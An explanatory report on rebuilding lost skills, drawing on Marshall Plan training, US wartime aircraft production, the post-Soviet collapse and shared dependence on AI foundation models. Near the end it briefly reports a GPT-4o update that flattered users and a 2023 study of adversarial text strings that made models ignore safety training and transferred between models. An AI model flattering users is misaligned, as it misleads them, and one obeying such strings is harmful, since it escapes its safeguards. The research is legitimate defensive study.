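Giorcelli followed the firms for 15 years. The table compares each group with firms that had asked for the same help but did not receive it. The productivity figures come from the 2016 draft, and the risks of closing come from the appendix to the published paper.

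| Help received | Productivity gain in the first year | Productivity gain after 15 years | Risk of closing (1 = firms that missed out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management training | 16.5% | 52.3% | 0.29 |
| American machines | Not significant | About 19.5% | 0.41 |
| Both | 23.1% | 86.5% | 0.16 |

The published paper has slightly lower figures for training, at 15 per cent in the first year and 49.3 per cent after 15 years, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*. The other productivity figures may also have changed. After 15 years, 90 per cent of the firms that had sent managers were still in business, compared with 68 per cent of those that had wanted to but could not.

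The gains from training were still growing after 15 years, but the gains from machines stopped after about ten. UCLA Economics' *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfer* suggests that the machines wore out and nobody nearby knew how to repair them. This is a guess, and the firms' technicians had at least been taught to operate the machines. Another likely reason is that training also affected later decisions. Giorcelli found that trained firms went on to hire more educated managers and invest more, while firms that had only bought machines did not. In a summary of the paper, she writes that firms that received both gained 12.1 per cent more in productivity over 15 years than the two separate effects combined.

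These data are unusually good for economic history, but firms that missed out were more likely to close. Those that closed were probably the weakest, so comparing only the survivors is likely to understate the benefit. When Giorcelli allowed for this, the range of possible effects became fairly wide, although the pattern stayed the same.

More than 90 per cent of trained firms adopted the new methods within three years and still used them 15 years later, but the methods hardly spread to other firms, even neighbouring ones. Trained firms had no reason to teach their competitors, and 88 per cent of the managers who went to America were still with the same employer 15 years later. This suggests that a society trying to rebuild a skill cannot just teach a few firms and wait for the rest to learn from them. The trained firms would need some reason to teach others, or a government would have to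 pay them to do it.

### Catching up with the hosts

Giorcelli's 2023 paper compares the Italian firms with the American firms that had hosted their managers. In 1951 the American firms were 52 per cent more productive. The Italian firms had been falling further behind in the five years before the programme, and began to close the gap in the first year after it. Their productivity then grew 7.8 per cent faster than that of the American firms.

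The paper describes the 7.8 per cent as a total over ten years in one place and as a yearly rate in another. A ten-year total of that size would have closed only a small part of the gap, whereas a yearly rate would have closed all of it in about six years. Giorcelli treats the result as a correlation, because nobody assigned Italian firms to hosts at random. Italian firms might also have been catching up because they were recovering from the war, but she obtained almost the same result when she took account of the Italian applicants that had missed out.

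Almost all the countries in the plan had regained their 1938 level of output by 1951, and the main aid ended in June 1952. The tours that Giorcelli studied took place between 1952 and 1958. Her studies are strong evidence that teachers from an intact economy can help firms improve, but those firms had already recovered. They were learning methods that most of Europe had never used, so the studies can't show how quickly people relearn a trade they have lost.

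### How much Europe needed the help

Western Europe was already recovering before the plan began. By 1947 industrial output had returned to prewar levels in many countries, according to the Congressional Research Service, though not in Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy or the Netherlands. The historian Alan Milward argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984) that the crisis of 1947 was partly a result of this success, because countries were buying so much from abroad to rebuild that they ran out of dollars. On this view, the aid sustained a recovery that Europeans had started themselves.

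In 1993 the economists J. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen argued that the aid was too small, compared with what Europeans invested themselves, to have sped up recovery much by paying for new factories, repairing infrastructure or relieving shortages of particular goods. They still considered the plan important, mainly because it encouraged governments to adopt policies that favoured markets and growth. The State Department required European countries to commit to stabilising their currencies and lowering trade barriers before it would accept their proposal.

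Italy's losses help explain how a fairly small amount of aid could be followed by a large recovery. At the end of the war Italian industry produced about a third of what it had in 1938, yet fighting and bombing had destroyed little more than 10 per cent of its capacity, by one estimate that Giorcelli cites in the 2016 draft, or 20 per cent by an older one. Transport was the bigger problem. With 70 per cent of the roads damaged and 45 per cent of the railways unusable, factories struggled to get materials and deliver goods. The government spent 90 per cent of Italy's Marshall aid on infrastructure and other public investment. By 1951, the year before the Productivity Program began in Italy, industrial output had passed its 1938 level. That recovery would have been very difficult if the war had killed or scattered most of the people who knew how to run the factories.

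The Italian figures also suggest a reply to DeLong and Eichengreen. A small sum can have a large effect if it pays to fix the one thing holding up everything else, and a repaired railway may put many undamaged factories back to work. Some evidence from within Italy supports this. In the 2023 paper, Giorcelli reports that she and Nicola Bianchi found that provinces that received more Marshall money recovered faster and then grew more strongly for decades. But this finding compares provinces within a country that was receiving aid, so it doesn't show how Italy as a whole would have fared without any.

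The dispute is therefore mostly about how much the aid sped up the recovery. Milward, DeLong and Eichengreen doubted that it explained why Europe recovered, and even those who give it more credit usually describe it as help for economies that could still do most of their own work. The Congressional Research Service calls the aid a stimulus that set off a chain of events.

### Improving a skill and replacing one

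The Italian firms that missed out are the closest thing to a test of how firms did without American teachers. About two thirds of those that had applied only for training were still in business 15 years later. They missed a large improvement, but they already knew how to make cloth or furniture and kept making it.

The tours depended on such knowledge. A manager who had run a mill for ten years could spend six weeks in American mills and see what to change in his own, but someone who had never worked in a mill would have brought home little he could use. The 24,000 visitors could make a difference because millions of people in Europe already knew how to do the work.

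The Polar Inuit had no such knowledge of kayak-making, so they probably could not have recovered the skill without the migrants. After several decades of deep delegation to AI, a country could be in the Inuit's position for some tasks and in Italy's for others. It would need years of teaching, as in an apprenticeship, for the tasks it had wholly forgotten. The United States did not have to provide this kind of teaching to Europe after the war.

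Even the shorter courses could take only a limited number of firms each year, because there were not enough host firms and other European countries wanted places too. The Americans took Italian firms in order of application, and some that applied in 1951 waited until 1958. Although the United States was then the richest country in the world and its industry was intact, it cut the programme when it had to pay for a war of its own.

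## How the United States moved civilian skills into war production

The American industry that taught Europe under the Marshall Plan had itself recently learned a lot quickly. In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 military aircraft, and leading economists doubted that the country could make so many. In 1944 alone it made about twice that number, according to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of wartime aircraft factories. Aircraft makers got much of their help from other American industries, above all car makers.

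American firms already knew how to build aircraft, but theirs was a small, young industry that had to expand enormously. The average firm dated from 1927. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, from the official history The Army Air Forces in World War II, workers still built planes largely by hand, so no two planes of the same model were quite alike. The expansion shows how much the skills of one sector can help another, but not how people recover a skill that nobody has kept.

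### Tools, engineers and designs

In late 1940 William Knudsen, a defence commissioner and former head of General Motors, gathered 69 car industry executives in Detroit. Time magazine reported that he outlined their part in building 12,000 extra bombers. Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, wanted to go further and use the industry's spare capacity to make 500 planes a day. *Debate; Reuther Plan* called that number ridiculous, because Detroit lacked some of the machine tools and skills needed to build aircraft.

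Detroit had presses, foundries and workshops for making dies, the shaped blocks that stamp metal into parts. Aircraft engines needed more specialised equipment. According to *Production Goes to War*, a government pamphlet, workers had to shape each of an engine's 8,000 pieces on a machine tool, and a single cylinder produced about as much power as a whole eight-cylinder car. One kind of machine bored the cylinders, and another ground the inside of the propeller hubs. These tools were scarce. Field (2025) notes in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that machine tools were almost the only goods rationed before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

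Ford and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney combined the skills and equipment of the car and aircraft industries. Ford made Pratt & Whitney's engines under licence in a new $11 million plant, which Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, began building before he had a contract. Time reported that Ford's workshops could make some of the machine tools that Pratt & Whitney had to buy, and that Ford's foundries could make the alloys. Ford kept most of Pratt & Whitney's methods and added some short cuts. Experienced Pratt & Whitney men came to Detroit "both to teach and to learn". Even so, the first engine tests showed that car workers found it hard to make parts as precisely as aircraft required.

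Skills also moved from car makers to aircraft firms. Ilzetzki describes how the aircraft firms hired managers from car makers and took their advice. The aircraft firms put their machines in the order of the work, scheduled parts to arrive when the assembly line needed them, and matched the speeds of their lines. Once parts were interchangeable, smaller workshops elsewhere could make whole sections of a plane. The workshops' share of the hours worked on a typical aircraft rose from 10 to 30 per cent during the war. The armed forces agreed to buy standard models and made later changes at separate centres, so the factories could keep repeating the same work. Douglas Aircraft developed cutaway drawings that people could follow with little training, and other firms copied the idea.

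Chrysler had never made a tank when Knudsen asked for its help in 1940, so it too had to learn from others. Its engineers visited the Army's arsenal at Rock Island, Illinois, brought back the blueprints, and built a full-size wooden model to see how the parts fitted together. Chrysler then made the tanks in a new factory outside Detroit.

Many of the car makers' war plants were also new. Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* lists the Buick and Dodge plants in Chicago as new construction. It also lists older factories that changed their product, such as a Connecticut piano company that made gliders. A firm that had to build a new plant mainly contributed managers, toolmakers and a way of organising work.

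### One bomber an hour

Ford's Willow Run plant near Detroit was the most ambitious attempt to apply car makers' methods to aircraft. Sorensen had visited Consolidated Aircraft, which designed the B-24 bomber, and compared its workers to tailors fitting a suit. He claimed Ford could build a B-24 every hour. Ford began building the factory in 1941 and planned it around an assembly line from the start.

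The Willow Run plant made only 56 bombers in 1942. Output rose to 37 in January 1943, 70 in February, 96 in March and 146 in April, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum's history of the factory. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee looked for waste in war production, visited twice to find out what was wrong. The company blamed design changes, but Truman was unimpressed.

Design changes were a problem for Ford's approach. Other aircraft makers stamped parts with soft metal dies, which they thought were gentler on aluminium. Ford used hard steel dies, which were more precise and lasted longer but repaid their cost only if a part stayed the same for a long time. The Army kept changing the B-24 as it learned from combat. Ford also had difficulty keeping workers, who at worst were quitting at a rate of 50 per cent a month. It reached production later than most other airframe makers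 and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first asked for.

By 1944 the methods worked. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* reports that the plant made 453 bombers in 468 working hours that April, or about one an hour. It made 5,476 in 1944 and 1945 together. The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* gives figures that add up to 8,685 for the whole war, but that total probably includes kits that other firms assembled.

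Ford had money, toolmakers, and more experience with mass production than almost any other company in the world. Consolidated was still building the same plane and could answer Ford's questions. Even so, Ford took about three years from the start of construction to reach the promised rate.

### Teaching supervisors to teach

Factories had to train new workers while the armed forces were taking experienced ones. In August 1940 the government set up Training Within Industry (TWI), a free scheme for firms with war contracts. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2021) reports that firms that applied lost an average of 23 per cent of their workers to the draft, and that 57 per cent had to start making a different class of product.

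TWI taught supervisors and managers, who could then teach everybody else. Its three courses were Job Instructions, on how to break in a new worker, Job Relations, on how to deal with people, and Job Methods, on how to improve the way a job was done. Each course had five two-hour meetings for at most ten people. The instructor began with a demonstration, and in later meetings the trainees showed how they would apply the lesson to their own jobs. They left with a pocket card of the main points. The designers had borrowed from a First World War scheme for shipyard workers, in which the teacher showed the job, explained it, had the learner do it, and checked the result.

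Most instructors were people with business experience whose employers lent them to the scheme. They took a fifty-hour course, learned to teach one of the three subjects, and usually went back to their own area to teach it. By 1945 the scheme had trained 1,750,650 people in at least one subject. With ten people to a group and ten hours to a course, this took at least 1.75 million hours of instruction, about what 875 people would teach in a year of full-time work. Preparation and travel would add to this, but the number of teachers is still small for a country at war. Draft boards helped by usually exempting managers.

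There were still too few instructors, and only 6,056 of the 11,575 firms that applied received any training. Which firms did depended largely on where instructors for each subject happened to be available. Bianchi and Giorcelli used this to compare trained firms with similar applicants that missed out. Sales at trained firms were 5.3 per cent higher within a year and 16 per cent higher after ten years. Productivity was 6 per cent higher within a year and 27 per cent higher after ten. Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, re-ran the analysis on the same data with other statistical methods and obtained similar results.

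The methods also spread to the trained firms' suppliers and customers, perhaps because a firm gains when the companies it trades with improve. The methods that Italian managers brought home after the war did not spread this way.

Training Within Industry (TWI) does not explain how the conversion began, because only 8 per cent of the firms it would eventually train had received a course by the end of 1942, when Willow Run and many other plants were already open. The study also measures firms' performance, not how quickly new riveters learned to rivet.

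### Whether the war made factories more efficient

Ilzetzki mainly asks whether heavy demand itself made factories more productive. The government placed orders with the factories it expected to do well, so orders and productivity would have risen together even if nobody had learned anything from filling the orders. To get around this, he uses changes in strategy, because the choice between bombers and fighters depended on how the war was going and not on how well a particular factory was doing. He predicts the demand on each production line from the output of all other lines making the same broad type of aircraft.

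Ilzetzki found that an extra 1 per cent of demand raised output per hour by about a third of 1 per cent within a year. The gain was about 60 per cent larger in factories that were already running their equipment for unusually long hours. These factories were also more likely to adopt assembly-line methods, and they sent more work to outside workshops. He calls this "learning by necessity". His evidence on the new methods is weaker than his evidence on output because he compiled it from newspapers and annual reports.

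On this account, people in a society that suddenly had to take work back from AI might learn faster than peacetime experience suggests. But the aircraft factories already employed people who knew how to make planes, and they could hire others from an industry with experience in mass production.

Field (2023) argues in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that the war made American manufacturing as a whole less efficient. He finds that total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital that went into it, grew by 3.05 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941 and fell by 1.40 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948. That would leave it about 9 per cent lower after seven years. Output per hour hardly grew over those seven years, even though factories had far more equipment. The fall in total factor productivity was steeper during the war, at 5.1 per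 cent a year from 1941 to 1945.

He attributes this mainly to sudden changes in what factories made. In his example, a factory gets steadily better at building B-24s, then stops, changes its machines, and starts again on the larger B-29 at a much higher cost. Its costs fall during both runs, so it appears to be improving at almost any time, but productivity may have fallen over the whole period. Shortages and hoarding also left factories idle at times. Most of what workers had learned was of little use after 1945, when the country stopped making most of those products.

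The result depends on how one values a B-29, which cost about three times as much as a B-24 but could fly further and carry more. There was no market price to settle the question. Field accepts that his figures for individual war years are uncertain and relies mainly on 1941 and 1948, which he treats as peacetime years. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Ilzetzki compares each production line with itself over time and with other aircraft lines, so his method leaves out what the country lost when a car factory stopped making cars. Field's totals include that loss but can't show which factories learned quickly. If both are right, a country can move skills between industries quickly, but it will waste a great deal of labour and equipment doing so. That waste mattered less to the United States than it would to a country short of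 food and power.

### What the build-up relied on

The United States had idle workers in 1940, though economists dispute how many. By late 1941 most of them had jobs, and factories then drew on women, teenagers and older people. The country also had time before it entered the war, when Britain and France were ordering American aircraft. By Pearl Harbor, it had spent only about 5 per cent of what it would spend on defence between 1940 and the end of the war.

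The rest of the economy kept working. Farms fed the workers, and no enemy bombed the factories. The government could pay for many new factories and machines, and by 1944 it owned about half as much manufacturing equipment as private manufacturers did. It reimbursed most aircraft makers for their costs, so a firm could afford to learn slowly.

By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all supplies of natural rubber, and the United States had few producers at home to turn to. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* describes how the shortage reduced productivity and weakened the armed forces, although many people had foreseen the risk and could have prepared for it with stockpiles or synthetic rubber.

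If American car makers had delegated tool design and production planning to AI by 1940, and the AI had then failed, the country would still have had its idle workers, farms and undamaged buildings. But Sorensen and his toolmakers would not have known how to lay out an assembly line, and Pratt & Whitney's engineers might not have been able to explain their engine. More workers or money would not have replaced that knowledge quickly.

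One sector can help another without having kept the exact skill the other has lost. Car makers knew little about aircraft, but they could help because they understood presses, schedules and interchangeable parts, and because a few thousand people elsewhere understood aircraft. An economy that had delegated much of its work to AI might still get by if some industries kept such general skills and a few specialists kept the rest. TWI's short courses, like the European managers' tours, also depended on what the people taking them already knew.

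## What the post-Soviet collapse shows about many industries failing at once

The post-Soviet collapse is the nearest modern case of a whole economy's sectors failing together in peacetime. In the early 1990s, nearly all Soviet industries lost suppliers, customers and money within the same few years. American car makers, by contrast, could still rely on working farms, railways and steel mills when they began building bombers. Most of the people who knew the work were still there after the Soviet collapse, however, so it shows how much an economy can lose even when its skills survive.

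### One supplier for a whole country

A factory in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, made hay balers for the entire Soviet Union. It needed a compressor part that only two firms made, one in Estonia and one in Russia. Linn (2004), in *Economic (Dis)Integration Matters*, uses the factory as an example of how Soviet planners organised industry. They typically chose one or a very few firms to make a product for the whole country, spread these firms across the republics, and moved goods between them on heavily subsidised railways. Tajikistan sent aluminium to Belarus, and Kyrgyzstan sent wool to eastern Europe.

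Soviet firms did not choose their own suppliers. Joskow, Schmalensee and Tsukanova (1994), in *Competition Policy in Russia during and after Privatization*, describe how about fifty ministries agreed production targets with the state planners, obtained the materials, and told each enterprise what to make. The ministries did much of the work that managers do in a Western company. The head of a Soviet factory might know a great deal about making gearboxes without knowing who else could supply the steel.

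Ministers believed that larger and more specialised factories were always cheaper, and a small number of producers made planning easier. Of 5,885 machine-building products, 87 per cent had only one producer. One enterprise in Podolsk made all the sewing machines, and one in Donetsk made all the hoists for coal mines.

These figures make the country look more fragile than it was. Brown, Ickes and Ryterman (1993), in *The Myth of Monopoly*, point out that planners defined products very narrowly, so in principle one-centimetre and two-centimetre nails had separate targets. A factory that makes one can easily make the other. When Joskow and colleagues sorted Russian output into 234 broader industries, only 3 per cent were true monopolies. For many goods, then, another factory had suitable machines and staff, although its managers and the customers might never have dealt with each other.

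### What broke

The planners' control weakened before the country broke up. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms gave enterprises more freedom from 1987, and many stopped meeting their targets. Harrison (2002) argues in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* that the system had depended on the belief that the state would punish disobedience, and that the strikes of 1989 destroyed that belief.

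In December 1991 the Soviet Union dissolved into fifteen countries. They soon had their own customs posts and currencies, and the system through which firms had paid each other collapsed. The Central Asian republics lost payments from Moscow worth between 5 and 30 per cent of their national income, and Russia raised the price of its oil. The Moscow Times reported that exports among the former republics fell from $321 billion in 1990 to $35 billion in 1993.

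The baler factory in Bishkek lost its Estonian supplier because it could not pay in dollars or other hard currency, and its production immediately fell by about half. Its Russian supplier kept delivering for a while in exchange for goods, but could not make up the difference. A farm near Kostroma, in Russia, cut its flock from 250,000 chickens to 150,000 after its special feed stopped arriving from Ukraine. The director gave birds to his workers' families, who could take only a few.

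Few experts had expected such a complete break. A 1990 study by the World Bank and three other international organisations assumed that the republics would keep a common market and currency. It warned that rapid reform could sharply reduce output, but suggested that recovery could begin within about two years.

### How far output fell

Official GDP fell by roughly 40 per cent in Russia between 1990 and 1998 and roughly 60 per cent in Ukraine between 1990 and 1999. In ten of the fifteen former republics, output in 1996 was less than half its 1989 level, according to *Disorganization* (Blanchard and Kremer, 1997). In the Great Depression, output in the Western industrial countries fell by between 20 and 30 per cent over three years.

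The true fall was probably smaller, because much business moved out of sight of the tax office and the statisticians. One study that allowed for this, cited by Blanchard and Kremer, still found a fall of 35 per cent across the former Soviet Union between 1989 and 1994. The economist Anders Åslund went further and questioned whether there had been a significant decline at all. He argued that Soviet statistics had overvalued the country's output, some of which had been worth little to anybody. Linn takes this criticism of the data seriously but argues that it cannot explain away the collapse in trade or the large rise in poverty.

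### How a worthwhile chain of production can stop

Output fell after the end of planning, although economists had expected it to rise because firms would be free to stop making useless things and find better uses for their workers and materials. Blanchard and Kremer offer one explanation, which they call "disorganization". Firms that depended on one another had to bargain for the first time, with no planner to force a delivery, no reliable courts, and often no other supplier to turn to.

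Their simplest model is a chain of firms, which works like this. A steel mill sells steel to a foundry, the foundry sells castings to a gearbox maker, and the gearbox maker sells gearboxes to a tractor factory, which can sell the finished tractor for 100. The castings and gearboxes fit only this tractor, so nobody else wants them. Each firm has to make its part before it can settle a price, because no court would enforce an earlier agreement. Suppose that any two firms split what they stand to gain from a deal equally. Working back from the finished tractor:

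- The tractor factory pays the gearbox maker half of 100, which is 50.
- The gearbox maker pays the foundry half of 50, which is 25.
- The foundry therefore cannot pay the steel mill more than 25.

Now a private trader offers the mill 30 for its steel. The mill accepts, the other three firms have nothing to work with, and the economy gets 30 instead of 100. Under planning, the ministry would have ordered the mill to deliver. The firms could also have kept the chain running by signing a binding contract in advance. For example, they could have paid the mill 40 and divided the remaining 60 among themselves, which would have left all four better off.

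Each additional firm in the chain halves what the foundry can offer for steel. If its casting must pass through n sales before the final product is complete, the foundry receives 100 × (1/2)ⁿ. In the example, n is 2. If n were 10, the foundry would receive about 0.10, and almost any other offer for the steel would stop production.

Western firms also buy parts that only one supplier makes. They usually avoid this trap because they could find another supplier if they had to, or because both sides expect to do business for years and don't want to lose each other's trust. Blanchard and Kremer argue that these protections were missing when everybody expected many of the old state firms to disappear. Their model exaggerates the danger by making half-finished goods worthless to outsiders. New firms can also eventually shorten or replace a chain, though they take time to set up.

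### Complex goods and simple goods

If this explanation is right, output should have fallen most for goods that need many different inputs. Blanchard and Kremer tested this on 159 goods in nine countries, mostly between 1992 and 1994. They measured a good's complexity as 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the inputs used to make it. A good made from one input scores 0, and one made from ten inputs in equal amounts scores 0.9. Cotton products scored 0.19, bread 0.34 and medical equipment 0.94.

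Output fell by 46 per cent on average, and by more for complex goods. On the simplest estimate, output of a good as complex as medical equipment would have fallen about 28 percentage points more than output of one as simple as cotton products. The gap shrinks to about 17 points after allowing for recessions, when demand for durable goods always falls because people can put off buying them. The complexity measure is crude, and it ranks logging above railway equipment. The pattern still held in estimates that accounted for lost subsidies and rising costs.

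Firms' survey answers are harder to interpret. In Russia, 82 per cent of firms said in 1991 that shortages of materials limited their production, compared with 46 per cent in 1992 and about 20 per cent in the next three years. The 1991 figure comes from before the government freed most prices, so price controls may explain much of it. By 1993 firms complained more often about a lack of money or customers. In Kyrgyzstan, though, 57 per cent of food processors named shortages of materials as their main problem in 1993.

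Later work on Ukraine gives the theory some support. Marin and Schnitzer, in *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, obtained the same result from 165 barter deals, and Konings and Walsh found in data on 300 firms that disorganization slowed the growth of firms that had existed under central planning. *Extending the economics of disorganization* (2001) repeated the original test for Ukraine and Kazakhstan and again found that output fell further for goods with complex domestic supply chains. But once it added measures of foreign trade, the significant factor was the complexity of trade with countries outside the Commonwealth of Independent States. That suggests the need to find hard currency did at least as much damage as the broken links at home.

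Others think that prices mattered more than broken links. Popov, in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered*, describes the collapse as a supply shock caused mostly by a change in relative prices. A factory that had been viable with nearly free energy could not survive paying the world price, however reliable its suppliers were. Both explanations can be true of the same factory, and Linn doubts that anyone can fully separate their effects. He cites one estimate that broken ties between enterprises caused a third of the fall in production.

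### People who left and herds that shrank

Blanchard and Kremer apply similar reasoning to a firm's key staff, a case closer to the loss of skills. Suppose a firm needs three experts, who each produce 1 as long as all three stay. If any of them leaves, the replacements are so much worse that output per person falls to 0.2. Each expert has an outside offer worth between 0 and 1.01 and must decide whether to take it before knowing what the others will do.

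Hardly any of the offers are better than 1. But each expert knows there is a small chance that somebody will leave, which makes staying worth slightly less than 1. Those with offers just below 1 therefore leave too, which makes staying worth even less, and so on. Expected output per person falls to 0.21, compared with 0.92 if the firm had needed only two experts. The model describes how a firm could lose its expertise because its experts expect one another to leave, even though nearly all of them would have been better off staying.

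About three million Russians, many of them highly skilled, left the other former republics for good and moved to Russia, especially from Central Asia. A Kyrgyz factory whose engineers had gone was in the same position as AccComp, the Finnish accounting firm, after its only specialist resigned, but the factory had less money to hire replacements. Many of the migrants struggled to find a place in Russia's depressed economy, so Russia did not always gain the skills that the other republics lost.

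Other losses lasted for more than a decade even though no one had forgotten a skill. Kyrgyzstan's sheep numbers fell from about 13 million in 1990 to about 3 million in 2002 because the country had lost most of its markets in the other republics. The people who kept the remaining sheep clearly knew how to look after them, but they had too few customers to make a larger herd profitable.

### Recovery with western neighbours and without

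The former communist countries recovered at different speeds. FREE Policy Briefs' *Stylized Facts from 25 Years of Growth in Transition* (2018) compares the ten that joined the European Union in 2004 and 2007, including the three Baltic states, with the other twelve former Soviet republics.

| Group | Initial fall in GDP | Years to lowest point | Years to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten that joined the EU | 25% | 3 | 11 |
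| Twelve other former Soviet republics | 51% | 6 | 19 |

The twelve later grew almost two percentage points a year faster than the ten for fifteen years, but they had fallen so far that they were still further behind.

EU membership itself probably explains little of the early recovery. If the eleven years are counted from about 1990, the average member had regained its old output by about 2001, before any of the ten had joined. Trade with western Europe, foreign investment and the prospect of joining came earlier and are more likely causes. Blanchard and Kremer explain why foreign investors could help in a way local firms could not. A foreign company with plenty of cash can pay suppliers on delivery and promise its staff their wages whatever happens, so no supplier or worker has to worry about whether the others will turn up. Trade also gave firms another place to buy a missing part.

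Poland opened its economy to imports in January 1990. The share of Polish firms reporting that shortages of supplies or workers limited production fell from 62 per cent in October 1989 to 10 per cent in April 1990. Poland had also freed most of its prices, which by itself would have ended many shortages.

The Baltic states are a more useful comparison, because they had been part of the Soviet economy. Their recessions were much worse than Central Europe's, but they recovered earlier and faster than Russia or Ukraine. Linn attributes this to better reforms and growing ties with western Europe. Albania had been so isolated under communism that the break-up of the Soviet bloc cut few of its links, and its recession was much milder than Georgia's or Kyrgyzstan's. It then grew quickly, helped by open trade and foreign money.

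Armenia provides the most direct evidence that outside help mattered. Linn cites an estimate that the loss of trade and the change in prices would have cut Armenia's GDP by 85 per cent. GDP fell by at most 65 per cent, and those who made the estimate attribute the difference mainly to reform and foreign financial support. The 85 per cent is a calculation of what would have happened, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

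There are other explanations for the gap between east and west. Most statistical studies find that countries that reformed further and faster had shorter recessions, and that starting conditions mattered less over time. Wars in Georgia and Tajikistan, and between Armenia and Azerbaijan, destroyed property and closed borders. The countries nearest to western Europe also tended to have the weakest ties to Soviet industry, reform the most, and attract the most investment, so it is hard to tell which of these advantages caused the gap.

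China reformed gradually and grew throughout the 1990s, which complicates the case for fast reform. Blanchard and Kremer suggest that China's supply chains were shorter, because Mao had scattered industry among many small factories, and that the government could still require deliveries to state firms. Linn adds that China, unlike the Soviet Union, did not break apart.

### Skills without suppliers

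The post-Soviet economies lost perhaps a third to a half of their output while most of their engineers, farmers and machinists still knew their jobs. A society that had delegated those jobs to AI, and then lost the AI, would face both broken links between sectors and missing skills. The repairs available in the 1990s would also be harder. A Russian nail factory could start making a size it had never made because its workers understood nails. If they had spent twenty years watching an AI system run the line, a second factory with the right machines would have been much less useful.

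The countries that recovered could also trade with and borrow from richer countries that the collapse had barely touched. Russia's recovery owed a good deal to the rising price of its oil exports. Poland, the Baltic states and Armenia drew on the surplus of other economies through trade, investment and loans, much as western Europe had drawn on American goods and dollars after the Second World War.

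In some ways the Soviet case was harder than a failure of AI would be. A failed AI system would not by itself create fifteen new countries, end a currency, or make courts useless, although it could stop payments if banks had delegated them. A government that kept its authority could order a steel mill to supply the foundry, and in Blanchard and Kremer's model that is enough to keep the tractor factory running. But an order could not restore the skills of foundry workers who had forgotten how to cast a part.

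Even in the worst-hit republics, the economy never stopped altogether. Retail trade grew easily because a shop needs little equipment and few special suppliers. Many enterprises also had their own lorries, building crews and even farms, because Soviet ministries had not trusted one another's deliveries. Firms short of money bartered. *Disorganisation or Self-Organisation?* criticises research on the collapse for overlooking the arrangements that people developed for themselves. This is evidence against the premise that no sector can restart alone, at least where people still know how to do the work.

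## Whether one failure could reach every sector through shared AI models

The end of the Soviet state disrupted industries in fifteen countries because one planning system had connected them. AI has no central planner, but many products that look unrelated depend on the same few models. A hospital's note-taking program, a bank's fraud checks and a school's tutoring app may all send their work to one foundation model, and if it stopped, all three would lose their AI at once. In the earlier calculation with ten sectors, almost all the risk of losing all ten came from a shared cause like this.

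### A few suppliers beneath many products

A company that sells an AI product rarely trains a large model itself. It usually sends each request to a model owned by a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs on chips in a cloud company's data centre. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that hundreds of products can therefore depend on one model. If that model has a systematic bias, the same bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation.

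Fewer companies supply the cloud infrastructure and chips that AI models run on. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) collects figures for chips from about the same time. Nvidia had 86 per cent of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made 70 per cent of leading-edge chips, and Taiwan had 92 per cent of the capacity for advanced ones. A new chip factory takes about five years to build and costs more than $20 billion.

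Pirrone and colleagues also calculate an index of the industry's vulnerability, from 0 to 1. They assume that computing, data, talent, capital and energy cannot replace one another, so the index would be 1 if any one of them failed completely. The six leading developers score 0.82, mainly because of energy (0.90) and computing (0.85).

The index concerns the making of new models and is not a probability. If Taiwan's factories closed, the chips already in data centres would keep running, and Pirrone and colleagues assume these chips last about four years. AI would become scarcer and more expensive over that time, giving firms a chance to react. A power failure or the collapse of a cloud company would take effect at once, though engineers could usually restore service sooner.

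AI developers have some protection against losing one supplier. Anthropic, for example, uses chips designed by Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. Developers' customers may have less protection than they think. A firm can buy its accounting, legal and customer service software from three companies whose products all run on the same model.

### Outages and faulty models

In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT, as *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) notes. News reports at the time listed Anthropic's Claude among the affected services too. Neither company's model was at fault, but a customer who kept one as a backup for the other would have lost access to both. The episode is evidence that rival services can fail together, but it isn't evidence that they can stay down for long, since service returned within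 hours.

Rival AI companies may also share a weakness in ordinary software. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software such as Node.js and Envoy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An attacker could have used it to run their own code on affected systems. Programmers had corrected the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. An attack through a component like this could damage several AI services in the same week, along with many systems unrelated to AI.

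A fault in one model normally reaches only the products that use it. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter users so heavily that the company restored the previous version within days. The fault affected everyone using the updated model, but it was easy to fix because people noticed it and the old version still existed. A fault that nobody noticed for years would be harder to undo, since firms might by then have deleted the older version and let go the staff who could have spotted the problem.

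Some weaknesses pass from one model to another. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of text that made those models ignore their safety training, then tried the same strings on commercial models. The strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. Separate development therefore gave some protection, but the amount varied with the pair of models.

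### Similar mistakes in models built separately

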